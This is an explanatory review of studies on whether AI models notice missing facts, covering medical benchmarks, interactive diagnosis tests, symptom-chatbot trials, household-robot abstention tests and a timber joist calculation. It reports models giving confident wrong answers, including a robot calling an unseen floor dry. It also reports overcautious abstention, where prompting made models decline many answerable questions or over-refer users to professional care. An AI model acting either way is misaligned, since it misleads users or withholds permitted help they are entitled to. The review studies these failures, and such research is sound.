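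The replacement option was also untrue for most of these questions. The pulse and blood pressure in the example are enough to show that the woman needs surgery, even if surgery is not on the list. A model able to identify the right answer therefore had no true option to choose. This may partly explain why GPT-5, which was the most accurate on the original questions, abstained less than GPT-4o.

GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, is also often highly confident when it is wrong. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that it had a calibration error of 0.146 on MetaMedQA and gave at least 90% confidence for 180 of its 237 errors. Its rate of confident errors was 13%, even with that higher threshold.

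### When the deciding fact is missing

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how models handle a missing examination. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrote the question without it. Each question has four versions, with the fact included or missing and with or without an option to abstain.

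They measured how unsure a model was by *conformal prediction*, which turns the probabilities a model assigns to the options into a set of plausible answers. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, in this case 30% of them.
2. For each one, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
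3. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For every new question, keep each option whose own score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. A model that gives the four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% has two answers in its set. One that gives them 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% has all four, and the larger set indicates more uncertainty. If the new questions resemble the ones held back, the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

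Machcha and colleagues report that adding an explicit option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing the key fact did. Part of this increase occurs because a model can keep more options when a question has more. When GPT-4o-mini answered MedQA questions with a step-by-step prompt, it kept an average of 5 options without the abstention option and 6 with it. It kept every available option in both cases, so the increase is not evidence that it became more uncertain.

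The pattern is also reversed for GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested. With a direct prompt on MedQA, its average set grew from 1.94 to 2.05 options when it could abstain, and from 1.94 to 2.65 when the key fact was missing. Its probabilities evidently responded to the missing information.

Its choices did not. The table shows results for MedQA with the direct prompt and no worked examples. "Correct" means the model chose the original answer, which still counted as right after the fact had been deleted.

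| Model | Correct, complete question | Correct, fact missing | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 61.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.2% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 54.5% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61.1% | 47.7% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.3% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 48.9% |

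The difference between the last two columns is the best evidence on whether a model recognises a missing fact. It is very small for Llama and Phi-4, and around ten points for the two Qwen models. Qwen 2.5 7B seems to abstain often mainly because the option is available, since adding the option alone reduced its accuracy on complete questions from 54% to 38%.

All four OpenAI models in the study have an abstention rate of exactly 0% in every condition, including GPT-4.1-nano, which was often wrong. The models may really never have abstained, but such a uniform result might also come from how the answers were recorded, which would be worth checking. The prompt also discouraged abstention by stating that exactly one option was correct and asking for the model's best effort.

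GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer 69% of the time without the key fact. It might have memorized some MedQA questions, which are public. But its accuracy fell by a similar amount on the private AMBOSS questions, from 76% to 60%, so memorization is probably not the main reason. More likely, the remaining details often made one answer the most probable.

For 38 of 49 questions with a deleted fact, human reviewers judged that a clinician would hold back, ask for more information or order a test. The Qwen models compared with these judgements abstained in only five of those 38 cases, and in two of the other eleven. The sample is small and the models are old, but this comparison is more informative than the larger tables because people checked whether the missing fact mattered.

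### How much does this say about real patients?

Models often pick a wrong answer when the right one is removed, which shows that they tend to accept the choices they are offered. That would matter if, for example, a tired doctor asked which of two drugs to give when neither was suitable. However, the high rates of wrong picks do not measure how often models judge prematurely in practice. Chatbot users do not list four treatments and leave out the right one, and a model that is free to write its own answer can recommend surgery.

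A visible option to abstain can also make a model look better than it is, because it shows that abstaining is possible, which nothing in an ordinary chat does. The effect of the label in *CLEAR* suggests that even the option's wording can double the abstention rate. However, a model may abstain less in an exam than it would with a patient, because an exam normally has a right answer and rewards guessing.

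Of these designs, deleting a deciding fact is the closest to a missing examination, provided that clinicians confirm that the answer depends on that fact. *ClinDet-Bench* can confirm this by arithmetic, but only for point scores. MedAbstain covers a wider range of medicine, but the deleted fact may be a symptom or the patient's age rather than an examination finding. A stricter version would delete only objective data, such as the woman's pulse and blood pressure. None of these tests gives credit for what would then be the most useful reply, "Measure her blood pressure before choosing between methotrexate and surgery."

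## Do models ask for the examination or test they need?

In an interactive test, a model starts with a few facts about the patient. At each turn, it can either give its answer or request more information, such as a missing blood pressure reading, which it then receives.

### One episode, step by step

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They split each report into a script of what the patient could know, a register of the examinations and tests the real doctors did, and the final diagnosis. The model starts with only one sentence, which gives the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the episode.

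Here is an invented episode, simpler than most of the journal's cases. A 34-year-old man has had abdominal pain since this morning.

1. The model asks where the pain began. Another language model, which plays the patient, replies that it started around the navel and has moved to the lower right.
2. The model requests an abdominal examination. A program looks this up in the register and returns what the doctors found: the lower right is tender, and the muscles tense under pressure.
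3. The model requests the level of C-reactive protein. The real doctors did not measure it, so the program replies that it is unavailable.
4. The model requests a CT scan and receives the image.
5. The model answers "appendicitis", and a language model grades this as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

The simulated patient answers only what the model asks. If the model had settled on a stomach bug after the first step, it would never have learned about the tense muscles. After 50 turns, the model has to give a diagnosis based on the information it has gathered.

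Each model also gets a complete version of every case, with the whole script and register at once. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy the model loses by having to gather the facts itself.

### Early models asked too little and used the answers badly

An early test of this kind used the hospital records of 2,400 patients in Boston who had appendicitis or one of three other causes of abdominal pain. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Three models built on Llama 2 could request one. WizardLM did so for only 64% of patients, Open Assistant for 88% and Llama 2 Chat for 98%. All three were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to gather the information than when they received it all at once.

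*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into conversations. The model saw the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could ask for the rest. Giving models this option reduced their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, compared with answering immediately from the same few facts. GPT-4 was an exception and did better when it could ask.

GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of the test questions correctly when given the full case, 45.6% when given only the first few facts, and 42.2% when given those facts and allowed to ask for more. It often repeated its questions or asked for things that were not in the patient's record. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversations as ordinary paragraphs, accuracy rose to about 48%. The patient's answers had therefore contained useful information, but GPT-3.5 used it badly when it came in a conversation.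 Srirag and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models, which hardly improved at triage as they received vital signs.

Li and colleagues got better results by making the model check its confidence before each turn. Three times, the model explained what information was missing and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. If the average rating was too low, it asked a question. This method closed about half of the gap between the model's results with only the first few facts and its results with the full case. Writing down what was missing also improved the questions. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had not mentioned any liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine.

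### Newer models ask more, but often for the wrong things

The table shows the results from *Hx2Dx*, published in November 2026. Partially correct diagnoses, such as the right type of disease without the exact subtype, count as successes.

| Model | Full case | Own questions | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
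| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |

GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given the full case but third when it had to ask questions. For the last column, Ravenda and colleagues gave the other models GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations, without its final diagnosis. Every model did better with these conversations than when it asked its own questions, and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as GLM.

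Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering evidence rather than interpreting it. The experiment supports this, but the conversations also contained GLM's written descriptions of scans and other images, so the weaker models may have benefited from those as well as from the questions.

The difference between the first two columns probably also exaggerates how much models would gain from asking better questions. A full case includes the results of every test the hospital did, sometimes even a biopsy that more or less gives away the diagnosis. The models may also have read some of these published cases in training, and would recognise a full case more easily than a single sentence from it. The study did not include the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may ask better questions.

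Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet GPT-6 Luna was right almost twice as often. Most models took slightly longer over the cases they got wrong. Stopping too early therefore can't be GPT-6 Luna's main problem. Apparently, it didn't ask for the facts that mattered. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models which asked more questions took better histories in non-emergency cases, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro asked noticeably few. But some models asked many questions and still scored poorly.

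### When models stop requesting tests

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on a harder task. A blood cancer specialist wrote 20 complex cases, each with three rounds: the first clinic visit, the first week in hospital, and the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model could request only one piece of information per turn, so it had to decide what was most important. It then gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

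The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the last. Genetic tests of the cancer cells, which the choice of treatment can depend on, became available in the last round, but several models requested only one or two items before committing to an answer.

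Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This does not prove that asking for more made them more accurate, because a stronger model may be better at both. The measure also counts every item equally, even though a test that could not change the treatment is not worth requesting. This hardly justifies failing to request the genetic tests, however.

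To find out what kinds of error the models made, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full. The most common errors were:

- *Search satisficing*, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation.
- Premature closure, here accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly.
- *Anchoring*, which means sticking to a first impression despite evidence against it.

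Braitsch and colleagues call these the dominant failure modes, but Claude Opus 4.6 found errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning it read. Wrong or incomplete diagnoses were much more common, with only 41.6% of those in the last round fully correct. One reason for the difference is that the list of errors left out incomplete investigation, which the researchers measured separately, and a model that doesn't request a genetic test can still reason sensibly about everything else.

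The diagnoses provide more evidence of anchoring, though it is also hard to interpret. Of the 323 cases in which a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, two thirds still had a wrong or incomplete diagnosis at the end. But half of the 307 diagnoses that were correct at first also ended up wrong or incomplete, mainly because the last round required a more exact diagnosis, including the genetic subtype. This stricter marking probably explains some of the apparent anchoring as well.

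### When nobody tells the model to ask

All of these tests tell the model that it can request information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models ask without being told they can, as in an ordinary chat. In its 500 cases, rebuilt from medical conversations and patients' questions, the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages. At each stage, the model writes a reply, and GPT-5.5 sorts it into one of four actions: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

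One of their examples is the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The model should ask for more information. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the model should send them to emergency care. If they had only skipped a meal and soon felt better, self-care might be enough.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When asking a question was the right action, the models did so in only 19.0% of replies. This rose to 33.5% when an added prompt told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending non-urgent care too soon. With the added prompt, GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases, but recommended professional care in 57% of the situations where it should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

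The 19.0% probably underestimates how often models asked anything, because each reply gets only one label. ChatGPT's May 2026 reply to the dizzy user told them to sit or lie down, listed the symptoms that would require an ambulance, and ended with several questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person may not get as far as the questions. That is a reasonable criticism of the reply's length, but the emergency symptoms should come before the questions if the user might be having a stroke.

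The test also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of the replies without the added prompt. When a reply is cut short, a question at the end is lost first.

*CARE-Bench* measures whether a model asks at the right time, not whether it asks a good question. The patient reveals the same facts at the next stage whatever the model asks. Models did better once they had all the facts. With the added prompt, they chose the right action at the last stage in 74% of cases, but they were right at every stage in only 35%.

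### How much do users leave out?

Real users often leave out facts they know. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, looked for such gaps in conversations from a randomised study they ran between August and October 2024. They gave participants written descriptions of common medical problems and asked them to imagine being the patient. A control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search.

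When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. During the conversations, they named one about 69% of the time, ranging from 65.7% for GPT-4o to 73.2% for Command R+. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a lower share than in the control group.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is about 60 percentage points. About 26 of these were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and about 34 afterwards. Facts that users never gave can therefore directly explain at most about 26 of the 60 points.

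The true share may be smaller, because the models also reacted inconsistently to what they were told. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Missing facts may also have contributed indirectly to the later loss. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct, so participants had to choose between them. With more facts, a model might have emphasised the right condition more.

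Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. In the other nine, or 30% of the 30, the model never received the rest. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in a similar share of all conversations, 31%, but 30 conversations are too few to rely on the match.

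The participants could see every fact on the screen and still left some out. An assistant therefore has to ask about vomiting blood, because it can't assume that a user would have mentioned it.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with tests that use simulated patients, such as *MediQ* and *Hx2Dx*. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult.

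### Letting the assistant lead the interview

If users don't know which facts matter, the assistant can lead the conversation. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on 4,421 cases. Accuracy improved when the system first asked for basic facts such as age, used its candidate diagnoses to choose further questions, and summarised the conversation before making a diagnosis. The full benefit appeared only when the system did all three.

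*InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that calculates what to ask next. Suppose a user has a sore throat and a cough, and the possible causes are flu, COVID and an allergy. A probability of one third for each could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, or that there is no evidence at all. To distinguish these, the system uses *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which can assign belief to a group of possibilities as well as to a single one. It might start with these invented numbers:

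- 0.5 for "flu or COVID", because a textbook links the symptoms to viral infections
- 0.1 for "allergy"
- 0.4 for "any of the three", which represents ignorance

The system turns these into probabilities by dividing the belief assigned to each group equally among its members. COVID gets 0.5/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.38, flu gets the same, and allergy gets 0.1 + 0.4/3 = 0.23.

The system then estimates how much the answer to each possible question would reduce its uncertainty, accounting for how likely each answer is. It starts with questions that split broad groups and later favours those that separate the remaining candidates.

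Suppose the system asks about loss of smell and the user says yes. This evidence assigns 0.8 to COVID and 0.2 to "any of the three". The system multiplies each old number by each new one and assigns the product to the diagnoses that both cover. COVID on its own gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. "Allergy" and "COVID" have nothing in common, so their product, 0.08, is added to ignorance. The system then divides each group's number among its members again, which brings the probability of COVID to 0.82. It needs 0.85 to give an answer, so it asks another question. If it has not reached 0.85 after 15 turns, it abstains.

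With GPT-5-nano, *InfoGatherer* answered 69.3% of MedQA questions correctly after an average of 7.4 turns. When the same model decided for itself whether to ask or answer, it was right 41.6% of the time and stopped after an average of 2.1 turns. *InfoGatherer*'s special mathematics explains little of this improvement, because a version with ordinary probabilities reached 67.5%. Planning the questions seems to matter much more. The task was easier than a real consultation in one respect, since each question came with a list of possible answers, which a user with a stomach ache would not provide.

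The best evidence from real people is a randomised trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which tested five versions of a Google chatbot with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their symptoms. One version let the user guide the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. Two asked the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, how severe it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions but had to keep asking for several turns.

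The researchers counted a result as correct if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four versions that led the interview were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The versions that used doctors' questions reached 77.5% and those that used their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model may therefore not need a fixed list of questions, as long as something makes it keep asking.

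This result supports structured interviews, but it covers fewer people than the headline number. Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases. Users may also have misremembered what their doctor said, or reported a diagnosis that the chatbot had already suggested. The trial did not measure whether people sought care at the right time. The questions were about symptoms and risk factors, so the trial does not show whether asking for a pulse or a temperature would have helped further.

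### Examination by proxy

An assistant that identifies a missing measurement still needs somebody to take it. For example, the 70-year-old with pneumonia could ask his daughter to count his breaths, because a rate of 30 or more a minute would add a point to his CURB-65 score.

Even doctors recognise fast breathing much better when they count breaths than when they estimate the rate. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, GPs who counted for at least 15 seconds recognised 86% of the patients breathing 22 or more times a minute, compared with 43% for GPs who estimated. Both figures are imprecise because the study was small, but 28 of the 33 counted rates were within two breaths of the reference measurement.

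A daughter without training may do worse. If she counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, missing one breath lowers the result by four, enough to turn a rate of 32 into 28 and lose the point. An assistant should therefore ask her to count for a full minute. Watching him on video may be no better, since *Remote Photoplethysmography Is an Accurate Method to Remotely Measure Respiratory Rate* cites errors of 2 to 6 breaths a minute when observers do this.

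A home blood pressure monitor gives a number that looks exact, but the assistant needs to know when and how the user took the reading. An old reading can mislead, as it may have done in the London study of people ordering the contraceptive pill. A user who has a monitor can avoid this problem by taking a new reading during the conversation, but that does not help if the cuff is the wrong size.

A guided self-examination provides weaker evidence. In the Beirut study by Abdul-Nabi and colleagues, agreement between patients and doctors about the flanks ranged from moderate to no better than chance. The video also covered only pain when pressing, not the signs of peritonitis, such as tensing muscles, so even a patient who followed it perfectly could not have told an assistant whether their belly was rigid.

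For anything visible, a camera works better if the assistant explains what it needs to see. *Telehealth and chronic pain management from rapid adaptation to long-term implementation* recommends a well-lit room with enough space to step back, so that the clinician can see how the patient stands and walks.

Relatives can provide more than measurements, but *Hx2Dx* can't show whether models would ask for their accounts. Ravenda and colleagues left out patients who could not speak for themselves, because someone else would have had to answer the questions.

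The interactive tests also make examinations unrealistically reliable. When a model in *Hx2Dx* requests an abdominal examination, it gets the findings a hospital doctor recorded. A chatbot that makes the same request of someone at home gets "it hurts a bit when I press", and has to judge how reliable that answer is. *InfoGatherer* can represent this uncertainty by assigning part of the belief from a vague answer to ignorance. If the user's answer leaves an emergency possible, the chatbot should refer them to someone who can examine them.

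## How do robots and engineering assistants handle physical facts they have not measured?

A chatbot depends on someone else to press on a belly or read a thermometer, whereas a robot with a camera can often look for itself. It must first recognise that it hasn't looked yet. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an elderly person who asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom, but it answers that the floor is dry, and the person may slip.

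To find out how often people ask such questions, Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of walks through buildings and had them write 500 questions for a robot. Of these questions, 32.4% lacked information that the robot would have needed. The participants wrote questions because the researchers asked them to, so the share may differ for people who live with a robot.

The team then built AbstainEQA, a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer, paired with 1,636 answerable questions from an older test. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, take the robot's role. In most of the test, the models receive a series of camera images from a tour of a building. In a smaller part, a simulated robot explores the building before it answers.

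The table shows the five types of unanswerable question. The percentages are *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions that a model or person declined to answer.

| Type | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table? | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside the box? (The robot cannot open it.) | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
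| False presupposition | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is no teddy bear.) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Preference dependence | Is the painting beautiful? | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Referential underspecification | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| All | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1% of the unanswerable questions.

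The overall figure of 42.8% understates how well Gemini recognised unobserved information. Only the first two types are mainly about facts that the robot could not perceive, and Gemini's recall on those averaged about 74%. The other types include questions such as one about the white cabinet, where the robot may have seen every cabinet in the house but not know which one the user means. It could also answer by describing what is on each of them. They also include requests for an opinion about a painting, where giving one does little harm and people did so a quarter of the time. Gemini's 74% on the first two types was still far below the 99% that people reached.

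### More caution without better judgement

Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that explicitly addressed abstention. With a general prompt of this kind, the recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but its *precision*, the share of its abstentions that were justified, fell from 76.9% to 56.8%.

Since the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures also show how many answerable questions the model declined. It originally declined 29 of every 100 unanswerable questions and 9 of every 100 answerable ones. With the prompt, it declined 76 and 58. The prompt made the model more reluctant to answer both kinds of question, adding about as many wrong abstentions as right ones, so the share of questions it classified correctly stayed near 60%.

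With a more detailed prompt, the same model had a slightly better balance, declining 62% of unanswerable questions and 41% of answerable ones. But with that prompt, a robot that explored the building declined almost every question.

In *ClinDet-Bench*, by contrast, a prompt to make a concrete check, by working out the lowest and highest possible scores, helped with both determinable and undeterminable cases. A robot could similarly check whether it has an image of the bathroom before answering a question about the bathroom floor, but AbstainEQA did not test this.

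### Answers from the wording alone

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, looked much more successful. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at judging whether questions were answerable from 59.6% to 86.5%. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with random images, accuracy was 85.9%, and with no images it was 86.5%. A simple program that used no language model and weighed only the words in each question also reached 85.9%.

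The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to recognise unanswerable questions by their wording. Many could be identified by words such as "who" and "design", probably because the unanswerable and answerable questions had different writers. Wording would not help with "Is the bathroom floor wet?", which contains the same words whether or not the robot has been in the bathroom. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the fine-tuned models gave the same answer to the same question in different scenes.

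A robot can also answer correctly without having looked. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to find an object in a house, then asked it multiple-choice questions about things on the route there. The robot ran on Qwen3-VL-4B, another small open model. It never reached the object in 200 trips and moved only about one metre on average, but it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. Without any images, the same model got 45.4% right from the question, the answer choices and the name of the target's room. Random guessing would give 33%. When the researchers showed the model images from the correct route, it got 57.4%.

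Some trips failed because of the test's rules, which ended a trip after eight steps without a change of position, even if the robot was turning round to look. The questions also had no option to decline, so the test could not show whether the model would have admitted that it had seen almost nothing. Even so, the result means that a robot's correct answers are poor evidence that it has checked anything.

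In 2018, Gurari and colleagues published VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, with the questions they asked about them. According to Wu and colleagues, about 38% of these questions have no reliable answer because the picture is blurred or dark, or something hides the object. The questions are more realistic than ones that annotators invent, because the users wanted answers and could not see what was wrong with their photographs. The most useful reply would often have been a request for another picture with more light.

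*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also introduces a test using unedited photographs that lack the evidence needed to answer the questions. It compares two rates: how often models recognise that a question is unanswerable when told to judge this, and how often they abstain when given only the question. The abstention rate is closer to what a user would experience.

### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, a method from 2023, lets a robot ask a person for help when it is unsure what to do. Like the MedAbstain study, it uses conformal prediction, but to produce a set of plausible actions instead of answers. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. Suppose a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when a steel bowl and a glass bowl are on the counter. If the set includes an action for each bowl, the robot asks which one the user means.

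The method works well only if the model's scores separate good actions from bad ones. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) warns that poor scores produce very large sets, which make a robot ask too often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses another weakness, that a small mistake early in a task can spoil a later step. It therefore has the robot attempt whole tasks and uses how often they fail to set how uncertain the robot must be before it calls an expert.

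Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes the decision depend on the cost of each mistake. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 points, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking an unnecessary question costs 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, because a person who insists might still persuade the robot. Let p be the probability that an instruction is clear, and suppose that the only alternative is that it is unsafe. Acting is better than asking when

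20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 18/19, or about 95%.

By the same reasoning, the robot should refuse when p is below 40% and ask when p is between the two thresholds. If the instruction might be ambiguous but cannot be unsafe, the robot loses only 5 points for acting by mistake, and the threshold for acting drops to about 83%.

Derner estimated the probabilities from repeated answers by three small language models and from their ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. On household instructions, CATWAY's average penalty was 0.28 points per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. It carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. It did not refuse everything, which would have added a 4-point penalty for every clear instruction. Outside the household, its penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons. It also needs eleven model answers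 for each decision instead of one.

These tests used only written descriptions, which listed the objects, the people present and the safety rules. In a real kitchen, the robot might not detect a child behind the door, and it would then calculate a high probability that an instruction is safe.

However long a robot explores, it needs a person to supply some facts, much as doctors need collateral history. In an example from *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asks for the vase that Anna gave them. The robot has identified a likely vase, but asks whether it was Anna's present and which of four bedrooms belongs to the user. It completed the task when the user answered, but failed when the researchers substituted a fixed automatic reply.

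Ordinary models seldom ask for clarification unless a system built around them makes them. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models 1,250 photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. Abstaining and asking for clarification both counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but it abstained or asked on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, did so on 16.5%.

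The models were best at abstaining when an instruction referred to an object that was not in the picture. They abstained on 41.3% of these instructions, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4's most common error was picking one of the possible objects. In both this study and AbstainEQA, several of the models tested abstained less often when they reasoned for longer.

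Yeke and colleagues count some plans as failures that would be sensible in a real home. In their test, a robot fails if it plans to search for an object that is not in the picture, or to squeeze something to find out how soft it is. Squeezing is wrong there because the robot has no sense of touch. But searching the next room for a missing object is reasonable, provided the robot doesn't assume that the object will be there.

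Prompting Gemini Robotics ER with clear guidance on abstaining, along with examples, raised its abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused all of them would have scored 100%. The prompting results in AbstainEQA suggest that some of the gain may have come from a general reluctance to act.

### Is this joist strong enough?

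An engineering assistant usually can't go and look. Suppose a user wants to turn a room into a store for books and writes, "My floor joists are 50 by 200 mm, span 3 m and are 0.4 m apart. Can the floor carry 5 kPa?" That is about half a tonne on every square metre. The assistant can calculate how hard the load bends each joist:

1. Each joist carries a strip of floor 0.4 m wide, so the load along it is w = 5 × 0.4 = 2 kN per metre.
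2. The bending moment is greatest in the middle of the span: M = wL²/8 = 2 × 3²/8 = 2.25 kNm.
3. The section modulus, which measures how well the shape of the joist resists bending, is Z = bd²/6 = 50 × 200²/6, or about 333,000 mm³.
4. The bending stress is M/Z = 6.75 MPa.

Whether 6.75 MPa is too much depends on the timber's strength grade, which sawmills normally stamp on structural timber. Under BS 5268, a former British standard, the permissible bending stress was about 5.3 MPa for grade C16 and 7.5 MPa for grade C24. The floor therefore fails with C16 joists and passes with C24. The standard allowed about 15% more for joists of this depth that share their load with adjacent joists, but that changes neither result.

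The user's description fits both grades, so the question is open under the determinability test. A lighter load would make it determinable. An ordinary bedroom floor might carry 2 kPa in total, which produces a stress of only 2.7 MPa. Joists of either grade can take that, so an assistant that insisted on seeing the grade stamp before answering would be abstaining excessively, at least about the grade.

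A stamp also can't show what has happened since the timber left the sawmill. If rot has destroyed 30 mm of the joist's depth in the middle of the span, the stress at 5 kPa rises to 9.3 MPa, which is too much even for C24. Rot often starts where the end of a joist sits in a damp wall. The bending stress there is close to zero, so the calculation would not reveal the danger.

A good reply would give the 6.75 MPa and explain that sound C24 joists pass this check but C16 joists do not. It would ask the user to look for a stamp first, because C16 joists fail even if they have no rot. If the stamp reads C24, somebody should check for rot by pushing a screwdriver into the wood, especially near the walls. Before anyone moves half a tonne per square metre into the room, an engineer should also check how much the floor sags and how well its supports hold.

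### Finding the one missing fact

A model that says "I need more information about the joists" has noticed a gap without identifying it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models can name the missing fact. They treat each problem as a set of variables connected by rules. In one of their examples, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The rule is

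eggs left = eggs at the start − eggs eaten,

and the problem doesn't give the number at the start. Exactly one more value is enough to solve it. If we know that the joist is free of rot, it is a problem of the same kind, with the grade as the missing value.

The model has to choose the right question from a list. Some of the problems involve planning how to stack blocks when the starting position is only partly known. In some of these, the best plan is the same whatever the hidden position is, so the right choice is "No questions needed." The table shows results from prompts that had no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. Li and colleagues ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025.

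| Model | School maths, equations | School maths, words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.7% | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |

The models did well on school maths problems, which contained few variables. This is encouraging for the joist question, which is also fairly short. On the logic and planning problems, which had about 40 variables on average, the models chose the wrong question more than half the time.

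A model might choose badly because it could not solve the problem even with all the facts. To check this, Li and colleagues counted only the problems that the model solved once it had the missing fact. This raised Gemini's planning score from 47.3% to 53.8%, but it did not change Gemini's logic score and barely changed those of the other models. Finding the missing fact in a logic problem is therefore a separate skill from solving the problem.

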